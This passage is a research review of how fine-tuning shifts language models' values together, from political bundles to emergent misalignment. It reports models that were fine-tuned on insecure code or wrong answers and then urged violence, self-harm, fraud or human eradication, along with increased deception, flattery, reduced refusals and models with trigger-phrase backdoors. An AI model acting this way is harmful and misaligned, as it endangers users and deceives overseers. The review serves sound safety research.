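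Graham and colleagues call this a possible "shallow lexical association", and in Gemma, answers to questions about literal left and right barely changed. But the same kind of association could spread a shift from economics to crime. If the model has learned that people call both free markets and long prison sentences right-wing, the label alone could link them. The model would still have learned this link from human text, but from how writers use the label, and it wouldn't need to have learned which opinions individual authors hold together. Testing attitudes that go together in surveys but that nobody describes as left-wing or right-wing would distinguish the two possibilities.

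### Workplace advice and food safety

Three of the other datasets resemble data a company might use. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance moved GPT-4.1 by −0.135 or +0.131, about three-quarters as much as the academic economics data. Training on about 50 answers from a human resources consultant who emphasises diversity moved it by +0.152. Those answers cover pronouns, pay equity and why women leave a company, so an American reader could easily guess the consultant's politics.

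The food-safety experiment used a scale from scientific to credulous instead of left to right. One set of 100 answers was accurate but written like a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 became more credulous about health (+0.48), religion (+0.44) and even architecture (+0.53). Its score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

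That could be a bundle, since people who write about food this way may well hold unorthodox views on medicine. But scores on the control questions also moved by +0.27, more than those on the science questions (+0.24). Training on plain scientific answers moved the control scores by −0.27. The judge was probably scoring tone as well as beliefs, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the scores.

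### Why music worked and sport did not

The music experiment comes closest to testing whether attitudes shift together when they are linked only because the same people hold them. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music that mentioned no parties or policies. In one version the answers favored country, and in the other they favored pop, indie and hip-hop. On the Political Compass, the model trained on the country answers scored +3.38 on the economic axis and +6.10 on the social one, well to the right of the model trained on right-leaning economics. It also scored 0.65 for extremity on the hard-right questions, more than twice the economics model's score.

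In surveys, people's economic views predict their other political views much better than their musical taste does, and the study of Facebook likes found little sign of a political divide in music. A model that had learned the public's correlations should therefore have moved further after the economics training than after the music training.

The stereotype of the country fan is much stronger than the correlation. Six models from different companies labelled the music answers and the forced-choice options without being told which side was which, and their labels matched those of Graham and colleagues 92% of the time. Graham and colleagues point out that this suggests the association is common in training data, but doesn't show how often human raters would agree.

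The answers also reveal more than musical taste. When asked what to play for children, the country version recommends Johnny Cash and "lyrics that aren't filthy". The remark about lyrics is a moral judgment, and even someone who had never heard of Johnny Cash could guess something about the speaker from it. The conversational style may also help, because the politics of a person giving opinions about their own life are easier to guess than those of a textbook author.

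The classical music set, whose speaker believes in good taste and is impatient with people who lack it, gave a more mixed result. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4.1 moved right on personal relationships (−0.18) but left on the environment (+0.09), and its average shift was close to zero. This looks more like an imitation of a particular sort of professor than a movement along a left-right line, which fits speaker inference.

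Terry ran the sports experiment in January 2026 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Every training example paired the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with an answer that was only a name. There were 99 examples for the South and 98 for the coasts. Terry then asked the model nine political questions, each to be answered with a single digit from 0 to 9. They included how much it supported abortion, immigration and each party.

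The original model put more than 95% probability on one digit in eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned versions spread their answers much more widely, and in similar ways. Both became more supportive of gun rights and also supported abortion. Each sometimes rated gay marriage 1, where the original rated it 9.

Terry offers several reasons for the lack of a partisan split. Fine-tuning may mainly have taught both versions to give opinions, since every training answer states one flatly and the original model usually denied having any. Both versions may also have become less coherent. The coastal model's explanation for one of its answers on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". When Terry asked the Southern model to explain its score of 1 for gay marriage, its replies sometimes defended the score, sometimes said that it had meant 9 and sometimes praised marriage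 equality.

The training settings may have contributed. Terry's learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, was 20 times the rate that Graham and colleagues used for Gemma. Other settings also differed, so the comparison is rough, but training at such a high rate on one question with 99 conflicting answers seems likely to damage a model.

Those conflicting answers also make the speaker hard to infer. No single person has 99 favourite teams, so the model can at best infer a group of Southern fans, and such a group is politically mixed. Suppose 55% of Southern fans and 40% of coastal fans take the conservative side of an issue. Even if the model learned these rates perfectly, its two versions would differ by only 15 percentage points. With one training run per version and nine questions, random variation could easily hide that difference.

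The two experiments differ in the model, the variety of questions, the reasons in the answers, and how strongly people associate each preference with politics. Terry's result remains weak evidence against the bundle explanation, and the music result counts for less in its favour than it first seems. Cutting the music answers down to the artist's name would easily show how much of the shift comes from taste. Repeating the sports experiment with a hundred different questions and some reasons in the answers would test whether those changes affect its result.

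### Values that are not partisan

Some researchers have trained models on general values such as honesty or achievement, where party labels can't explain why values shift together. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used 15 values and eight model versions from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo families. They drew on four existing sets of preference data, in which each request comes with two responses, one rated better than the other. For each value, they kept the pairs where only one response expressed it and trained the model to prefer that response, even if the original raters had preferred the other. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

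The models then wrote about 212 political issues, and another model listed the values in each response. Models trained for justice often expressed fairness and equality too, those trained for creativity expressed innovation, and those trained for empathy expressed understanding.

These pairs are close to synonyms, so they would appear together under almost any explanation. The list also shows the most common values in the responses, not those that increased the most, and empathy and understanding appear on it for nearly every target. These results come from models that were also instructed to express the target value. In the post-trained version of Mistral Nemo, training alone raised the average frequency of the target value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the instruction alone raised it to 42.9%. For post-trained models, the pairs are therefore better evidence of what a model associates with the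 word "justice" than of how the effects of fine-tuning spread to other values.

The training data provide another explanation. If responses that express justice usually express fairness as well, Arora and colleagues were rewarding both at once. The same problem affects their finding that training for creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests, and did so more than training for violence or deception. On Schwartz's circle, creativity belongs to self-direction, roughly opposite conformity and security, so a creative person might well care less about rules. But it is equally possible that in the training pairs, the creative response tended to comply and the other tended to refuse. One could test between these explanations by counting how often the chosen and rejected responses differed on each of the other values, then checking whether the model's values shifted beyond what it had directly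 learned to prefer.

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B to rate statements, such as a belief in open and honest communication, from 1 to 6. The statements covered 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's list. In each run, they lowered the ratings for one value. On new statements, ratings for that value fell by about two points on average, while ratings for the other 19 changed by only 0.12 to 0.21 points.

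This is weak evidence that values don't move together, because the training data also included the other values with their original ratings, so the models learned to keep them unchanged. The result does show that the coupling is not rigid, since a modest amount of training can shift achievement without also shifting power. *Survey-to-Behavior* also reports side effects as averages of absolute changes, so we can't see whether neighbouring values fell and opposing ones rose. Leaving the other 19 values out of the training data and reporting each one separately would properly test Schwartz's circle.

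The changes carried over to behaviour, at least in one model. After the same kind of training, Qwen3 8B's judgments of moral dilemmas from Reddit moved in the expected direction by an average of 11.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for Llama and 0.9 for Falcon. Nie and colleagues also trained models on whole profiles of values and had them play text adventures. Training Qwen on a profile that gave little weight to power and more to concern for others cut its power-seeking by about a fifth and the harm it did to other characters by nearly half. The same profile hardly changed how Llama and Falcon played.

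### When values move together because of refusals

A project from July 2026 tried to predict, before training, how post-training data would change a model's values. The researchers used 43,960 requests, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values, and ranked the values by how often a model favoured them. They followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training. Training on example responses raised the weight it gave to values such as trauma responsiveness. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then reversed much of this and raised values such as luxury and sexual freedom. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

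The researchers predicted such changes by measuring how the activations for the training responses differed from those for the alternatives, averaging the differences over the dataset, and checking how closely the average aligned with a direction for each value. The predictions were usually better than chance. For a dataset of buggy code, comparing the texts alone didn't help predict the changes, but the model's activations predicted them moderately well.

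Much of this success may come from how readily models refuse requests. In the test, the response that most strongly favours certain values is often a refusal. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy something. If a model becomes more or less likely to refuse, its scores on all these values therefore rise or fall together. This pattern would look like a large bundle of values, but it would come from safety training and would not appear in any survey of people.

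The researchers then rewrote the test to remove refusals from both the requests and the sample responses. The values that had been linked to refusing still tended to move together, though less strongly, so something broader than refusal must connect them, such as a general caution. This pattern might come from human text, since human values show a similar contrast between security and conformity on one side and pleasure and stimulation on the other. But it might also come from training, since every developer trains assistants to be cautious, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

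The project also found that Olmo became less safe after training on a dataset meant to make models harmless. The dataset's preferred responses were safer than its rejected ones, but they were still worse than what Olmo would have written by itself. The direction of a shift depends on how the model behaved before training, which may be why training on balanced economics data moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

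None of these studies of general values compares the shifts it reports with correlations between people's values. For now, the preference data and the models' tendency to refuse explain the results at least as well as attitude bundles in human text do.

### Whether shifts follow local bundles

If a model has learned each public's bundle of attitudes, how its values shift should depend on whose views it is expressing. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) provides some relevant evidence from models tested in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian with 239 statements from European voting advice tools, which match voters to parties.

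Before any political training, the language of the question made little difference to the models' views. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models favoured somewhat more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Weeber and colleagues then used DPO to train Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B to agree with left- or right-leaning statements from English party manifestos. This shifted the models' views by nearly the same amount in all five languages.

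The experiment shows that opinions learned in English carry over to Italian. It doesn't test whether a model trained on part of a bundle adopts the rest, because the manifestos covered all eight policy issues in the test, from migration to the welfare state. Language is also a poor proxy for a country's public, since Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may not bundle their views alike. Still, the result suggests that asking in another language isn't enough to elicit another country's bundle. Weeber and colleagues note that earlier work on cultural values, which included non-Western languages, did find differences between languages after fine-tuning.

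Graham and colleagues' German test is more useful here because the training was narrow and the party system was not American. They gave their models the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, a German government agency's voting tool with 38 policy statements. The original GPT-4.1's answers matched the Greens' positions most closely. After training on right-leaning economics in an assistant's tone, its answers most closely matched those of the FDP, a free-market party with liberal social views (77%), and matched those of the far-right AfD much less (50%). The answers of the model trained on country music most closely matched the AfD's positions (89%).

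GPT-4.1's shift to the right on economics did not bring the full set of American conservative positions with it. On the Political Compass, the model moved almost ten points to the right on economics and only about two towards authority, which suggests that its economic views changed while its social views mostly stayed put. That would be enough to place it nearest the FDP. It seems less likely that GPT-4.1 was applying a German bundle, in which enthusiasm for markets often goes with social liberalism.

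## Fine-tuning on harmful data and the competing explanations

The best-known joint value shift has little to do with party politics. Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, answered with code that contained security vulnerabilities. The requests did not ask for insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including, according to Domingues and colleagues, advice that users electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash, and calls for the eradication of humanity.

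How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on insecure code in 2026, the average rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight main questions was 0.00. On their larger test, however, the rate of discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the gap between its original level and 100%.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that two control datasets did not have the broad effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. The contrast between the second control and the original dataset favours speaker inference, since writing insecure code on request is little evidence of malice.

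The educational control may have a simpler explanation. A model asked for insecure code may well write it without any training, so training on these examples would change the model little. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) mentions a similar explanation for why asking for a bad trait during training reduces its spread: the trait is less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change. Comparing the two kinds of training after they have changed the weights by the same amount could test this.

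### A bundle, a villain or a reversal of good conduct

Thousands of insecure programs are much better evidence of malice than one. Suppose that one author in 1,000 is a saboteur who puts a vulnerability in every program, and that everyone else leaves one by accident 5% of the time. After one insecure program, the chance that its author is a saboteur is 2%. After two it is 29%, and after three it is 89%. (A programmer who knows nothing about security would fit the data equally well, so the model must have some other reason to prefer the saboteur.)

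But people who write malicious code may not want to eradicate humanity. We know of no survey that measures whether they do, and most of them probably just want money. In fiction, however, the villain who sabotages computers and despises the human race is a stock character. A third possibility is that the model has learned to reverse good conduct in general, without representing any particular kind of person.

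If the model had simply reversed its conduct, all kinds of bad behaviour should increase together. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions. The typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, while sampling error alone would produce a difference of about 0.07. Deception increased more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets. But the misalignment rate alone accounted for about 60% of the variation in the models' profiles. These results are consistent with a strong general tendency towards bad behaviour, but not with a complete reversal that looks the same every time.

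### Features for villains and sarcasm

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, examined GPT-4o's internals to find what had changed. They first showed that training on code was not necessary for misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and maths, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o's suggestions for making quick money included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

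The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It is hard to see how that could happen if fine-tuning merely wore away the safeguards. (With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for wrong answers instead of showing it examples, OpenAI's o3-mini became more misaligned without safety training than with it, so safeguards do seem to matter there.)

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ran the model on the same 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of the output incoherent.

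The most powerful of the ten, which OpenAI named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives three examples: German airmen in the Second World War laughing about firing on a crowd, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plotting to trap Harry into marriage, and another fictional character boasting about a system for seducing women. In chat data, the feature responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, satire or fan fiction.

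Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it write like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions nearly eliminated misalignment in those trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in those trained on bad legal advice. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors.

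These results favour speaker inference, and they suggest that the speakers a model infers come more from text than from any real population. A satirist who recommends something reckless doesn't mean it and may be a decent person, so if the model were copying satirists' own attitudes, sarcasm should not make it more dangerous. But terrible advice in print often comes from a villain or a joke, and a model that learned this could well produce both. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also links such features to web narratives about villains and domination.

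Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment, so it is unsurprising that some represent villains. Fine-tuning on subjects as bland as car maintenance activated the same features, which is more informative. However, no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model, and *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

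Good behaviour spread too. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all its misalignment, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. A general switch between good and bad behaviour would explain why health advice can correct a model trained on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* traced much of a similar recovery to response length, so this result should be checked for the same effect.

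### False answers that harm nobody

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment by training Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers. The answers covered maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and were sorted into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the lowest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. As the maths answers used in training got worse, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to more than 60%.

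People who are bad at arithmetic are not known for wanting to hurt others, so attitude bundles in the public can't directly explain a link between the two. Speaker inference explains it better, because an honest person can make a mistake in one step of a calculation, but someone who calmly writes nonsense is probably lying or joking. The traits that increased most inside the models were dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, which fits this explanation.

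Villegas-Suarez and colleagues themselves attribute the misalignment to a conflict between what the model asserts and what it still represents as true. In a second experiment, they taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 recent events whose real outcome it already favoured. The more strongly a probe still ranked the true outcome above the false one after training, the more misaligned the model was (correlation 0.96).

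They also taught each false fact in two ways. One set of answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The training data contained only the answers, not the instructions or stories. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the story-based answers caused less misalignment.

A general axis from good to bad doesn't easily explain this difference, because both sets assert the same falsehood and filters for harmful content flagged almost nothing in either. The internal conflict explains it, and so does speaker inference, since someone who sincerely believes a falsehood isn't a liar. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. A simple word-based classifier could also tell the sets apart, so an evasive style may have contributed to the difference.

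In Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4o, however, fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice. The difference may be partly due to their scoring method. Obviously wrong advice led to more satirical answers, which their judge classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

### Why a general change may be easier to learn

The explanation may not need a speaker. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that training finds the general solution because it is easier to reach than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* lists their three comparisons: the general solution has a lower loss (less error on the training data), is more stable (small disturbances damage it less), and has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

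A toy calculation shows how a general solution could be easier. Suppose a model's activation for a medical question is G + M, where G is common to all questions and M is specific to medicine. Let G and M be at right angles, with squared lengths of 4 and 1. Training has to raise a "give bad advice" score by 1 on medical questions, where the score is the product of the activation and a set of weights. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

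(G + M) / 5,

which has a squared size of 0.2. On a question about something else, the activation shares only G, so the score rises by 4/5, or 0.8. Changing the weights by M alone would leave other subjects untouched, but that change has a squared size of 1, five times as large. Training that favours small changes will therefore choose the general solution, even though it never learned anything about who gives bad advice.

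Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning schedules and found no better-aligned run with a similar or lower loss, which fits this account, though they tested only one model and one subject. The account competes with speaker inference, but less with the idea that the pattern comes from text, because it doesn't explain why "bad" is a simple direction in the first place. If cruel remarks, criminal schemes and terrible advice come from the same characters in text, a model could represent them more efficiently together.

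Ease of learning alone also can't explain why the educational control didn't produce broad harm. The general solution should be equally easy to learn whatever the user's reason for asking, unless the request changes what the model has to learn.

### Format and distance from the training data

If the effects of fine-tuning spread through whatever questions have in common, questions that resemble the training data should be affected more. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), using 12 combinations of six open models and four harmful datasets. They collected 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive an evil answer. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's activation for each prompt was from its average activation for the training prompts. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from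 0 to 100.

Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. In the original models, the correlation was almost zero (−0.07). Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 before calculating the correlation and reported the best layer for each combination. Both choices make the correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts at a layer chosen in advance, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

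Part of the effect may come from how much freedom a prompt allows, since "write me a poem" leaves more room for an evil answer than "translate this sentence". For the medical, financial and sports advice datasets, open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, so the effects of freedom and distance are hard to separate. Open-ended prompts were not closer to the insecure code dataset, and distance from the training data still predicted the answers there.

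Li and colleagues then changed the format of the data while keeping the content. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as advice to a programmer. They also reformatted a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Putting the same content in code instead of conversation cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The bundle explanation doesn't easily account for the fact that the unpopular tastes cause misalignment, since people don't usually expect someone who likes bad recorder music to be violent.

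A person's attitudes do not depend on whether they express them in Python, so format effects of this size favour an explanation based on shared features of the prompts over one based on a bundle of attitudes. Speaker inference can partly explain these effects, because a function that returns "I like recorder solos" is weaker evidence about its author than the same sentence in conversation.

Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models misaligned by different datasets had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This looked like good evidence for a general axis from good to bad. But Li and colleagues got similar figures only when both datasets were conversational.

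| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |

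The direction for bad medical advice was closer to the direction for a taste for recorder solos than to the direction for the same medical advice in code. Removing another dataset's direction from a model could also make it more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. So these models do not seem to share one axis from good to bad, or else the usual method of measuring the axis picks up a lot of the data's format.

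Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of an evil persona. When they instructed four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and evil averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the models. With eight evil examples in the prompt, the average was +0.43, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

This is good evidence against a complete switch to a villain who answers every question. It is weaker evidence against speaker inference, because the latent posterior formula makes the probability of each speaker conditional on the text so far. A fine-tuned model could assign a high probability to the villain after a question like those in its training data, and to the usual assistant after one about French grammar. Similarly, models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase were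 misaligned only when the trigger was present.

### Narrow training in good conduct

In June 2026, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, to be helpful with no regard for safety. It then gave harmful responses to 92.1% of 240 dangerous requests.

They next wrote four constitutions, sets of principles for an assistant to follow. Under the consequentialist constitution, the assistant should judge actions by their results; under the deontologist one, by duties and rules; and under the virtue ethicist one, by the character they express. Under the fourth, called "subordinate", it should serve human goals and accept human authority. They had another model revise harmful answers to follow one of the constitutions, then trained Mistral on 500 of the revised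 answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The revised answers covered either many kinds of harm, only harassment, or only illegal acts.

| Constitution | Many kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Weapons, after harassment only | Misinformation, after illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
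| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

(All figures are percentages of harmful responses. The last two columns cover chemical and biological requests and misinformation requests, after training from which the researchers had removed examples about weapons and misinformation, respectively.)

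Every kind of narrow training made the model much safer in areas that the training had not covered. Either a general axis from good to bad or a habit of refusing would explain this. A model that learns to decline requests for help with harassment may decline anything that sounds dangerous, without acquiring any new values. The toy calculation above predicts the same thing, since dangerous requests have a lot in common.

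The models' ethical views are harder to explain as refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of each theory. Before safety training, agreement was 61% for the utilitarian statements and 63% for the deontological ones. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements and 32% of the deontological ones, while the deontological model agreed with 35% of the utilitarian statements and 96% of the deontological ones. A single axis from good to bad can't explain why the two models' views shifted in opposite directions as both became safer.

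Speaker inference can explain this result, but so can the wording of the training answers. The revising model was given the constitution and may have explained its refusals in the constitution's terms. The deontological model's later answers are full of phrases like "inviolable moral duties". If the training answers contained similar phrases, the model could have learned the theory directly from them, without having to infer a deontologist from the way someone refuses to harass a colleague. Consequentialism and deontology also contradict each other on many of the test items, so a model that learned to accept one could reject the other without having learned how philosophers' views cluster.

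A stricter version of the study would remove the reasons and keep only the refusals. It could then test for attitudes that go together among real consequentialists but don't follow from consequentialism. As it stands, the study supports something richer than a single "good assistant", but it doesn't show that this comes from people's attitudes.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found that the spread of a trait follows a simple rule. They fine-tuned five open models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users in legal or medical conversations. They measured how often the same trait appeared on other subjects as they varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings.

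The rule becomes visible after a probit transformation, which converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. On this scale, the rate elsewhere was close to a straight-line function of the rate on the trained subject:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the transformation, β is the slope and α is a constant. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Predicting a model left out of the fitting was harder, with a median of 94% of the variation explained for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice.

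Does this need any account of human attitudes? Suppose an answer is unsafe whenever a hidden score, which varies normally from one answer to the next, passes a threshold. If training raises the score by m on medicine and by s × m on home repairs, then

Φ⁻¹(medical rate) = (m − t₁)/σ₁ and Φ⁻¹(repair rate) = (sm − t₂)/σ₂,

where t is the threshold and σ the spread of the score for each subject. Eliminating m gives a straight line with a slope of sσ₁/σ₂. Any mechanism that raises the two scores in a fixed ratio will produce such a line. The ratio s could come from correlated attitudes, from overlapping prompts or from a general axis, so the straight line is no evidence for one over the others.

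The slope is more informative, because it depended on which layers the researchers trained. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, for instance, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. Correlations between people's attitudes are the same whichever layers are trained, so they can't be the only thing that determines the slope. The result also shows that training can find a fairly narrow solution. Changing weight decay, by contrast, moved the slope by at most 0.13. Flattery spread almost completely, with a slope near 1, whichever layers the researchers trained.

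Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found another regularity with no obvious link to human attitudes. They trained 120 versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under a particular system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The farther the model's activations under that prompt were from its activations with no prompt, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. This suggests that both values and unrelated habits such as mentioning goblins can spread through a model's usual assistant persona.

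Both studies test whether one trait, such as giving unsafe advice, carries over from one setting to another, such as from medicine to repairs. The bundle explanation is about different attitudes shifting together. A more direct test would train models to flatter users and measure how much less honest or more cautious they became. It would use pairs of traits whose correlations in people psychologists have already measured. If the sizes of the changes followed those correlations, and more closely than they followed the overlap between the prompts, human attitudes would explain part of the shift.

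## Tracing the shifts to pretraining text and changing that text

Even if a model's shifts exactly matched the correlations between people's attitudes, we wouldn't know where the model got the pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning experiments can't show this, because every copy of the model has already learned from the same pretraining text. Researchers have to trace a shift back to the documents that led to it, or change the documents and pretrain the model again.

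Tracing a shift to pretraining text shows only that certain documents resemble what the model has learned. Changing the text can show whether it causes the shift, but this takes more compute. A single pretraining run in one of the studies below took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so most researchers use small models or change only the last part of pretraining.

### From features to web documents

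In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment to its source in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned copies of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. After this, 17% to 35% of the copies' answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. They also fine-tuned copies on good advice in the same fields, so that comparing the two kinds of copy would cancel out changes that come from the field alone.

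In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play were more active in the misaligned copies, while features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active. But most of the 200 features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment, so the researchers read their descriptions and picked out 126 promising ones across the four models.

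When they steered the well-behaved copies with these 126 features, 25 of the features produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. It made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from the same lists had almost no effect. However, the features that changed most in fine-tuning were not the ones that steered most strongly, so it is less clear which of them fine-tuning relies on.

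Vetter and colleagues then looked for text that activates these features. The models' training data are not public, so they used a million web documents, split equally among 24 topics, from Dolma 3, the open dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models. For each of 23 features, they examined the 1,000 documents with the highest average activation.

Some features responded to villains, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Others responded to descriptions of domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject, and many of the top documents were opinion pieces about politics or morality.

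A villain is a plausible source for a bundle, since one character may lie, bully and want to rule the world. But ranking documents by a feature only shows what the feature responds to, not how often those traits appear together in text or whether a model that had never seen such documents would lack the link. Because the topics were mixed equally, the ranking also can't show how common villains are in ordinary training data. It would be more informative to count how often the same author or character both gives dangerous advice and desires power, and to compare that with how often they do only one of the two.

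### Why the villain stories did not make models misaligned

If such documents taught the models this pattern, training on more of them might make the models show it. Vetter and colleagues tried this with documents for three of the features. One model wrote a matching user request for each document, and another removed web clutter from the documents while keeping their content and tone. Models fine-tuned on these pairs never gave more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and they often became incoherent.

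GPT-4o-mini then wrote new requests and answers that used the documents only as inspiration. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.8%, with far less incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents also caused some misalignment, so part of the effect came from the rewriting. At the same learning rate, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% with the selected documents and 4.0% with random ones.

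The failure of the human-written documents is weak evidence against human text as the source of the shifts. Training a model to answer questions with fan pages mostly teaches it to write fan pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant, and a short reply in character would do that more efficiently than a web page. GPT-4o-mini may also have added associations of its own. Human writing can shift a model's values in other settings, as the think-tank answers did in Graham and colleagues' experiment.

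### Misalignment follows the task

The same harmful attitude can appear in many kinds of writing. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues separated the topic of a request from the task the model has to do. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and wrote a harmful dataset for each of the 12 combinations. In the medical advice set, for example, the assistant tells someone who feels better that they can simply stop taking their antidepressant. In the finance summaries, it leaves out a passage's warnings.

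They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B on one combination at a time and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks, and it was usually highest on the task the model had trained on. The exception was advice and tutoring, two tasks where answers can include instructions for the user. Training on either one strongly affected the other.

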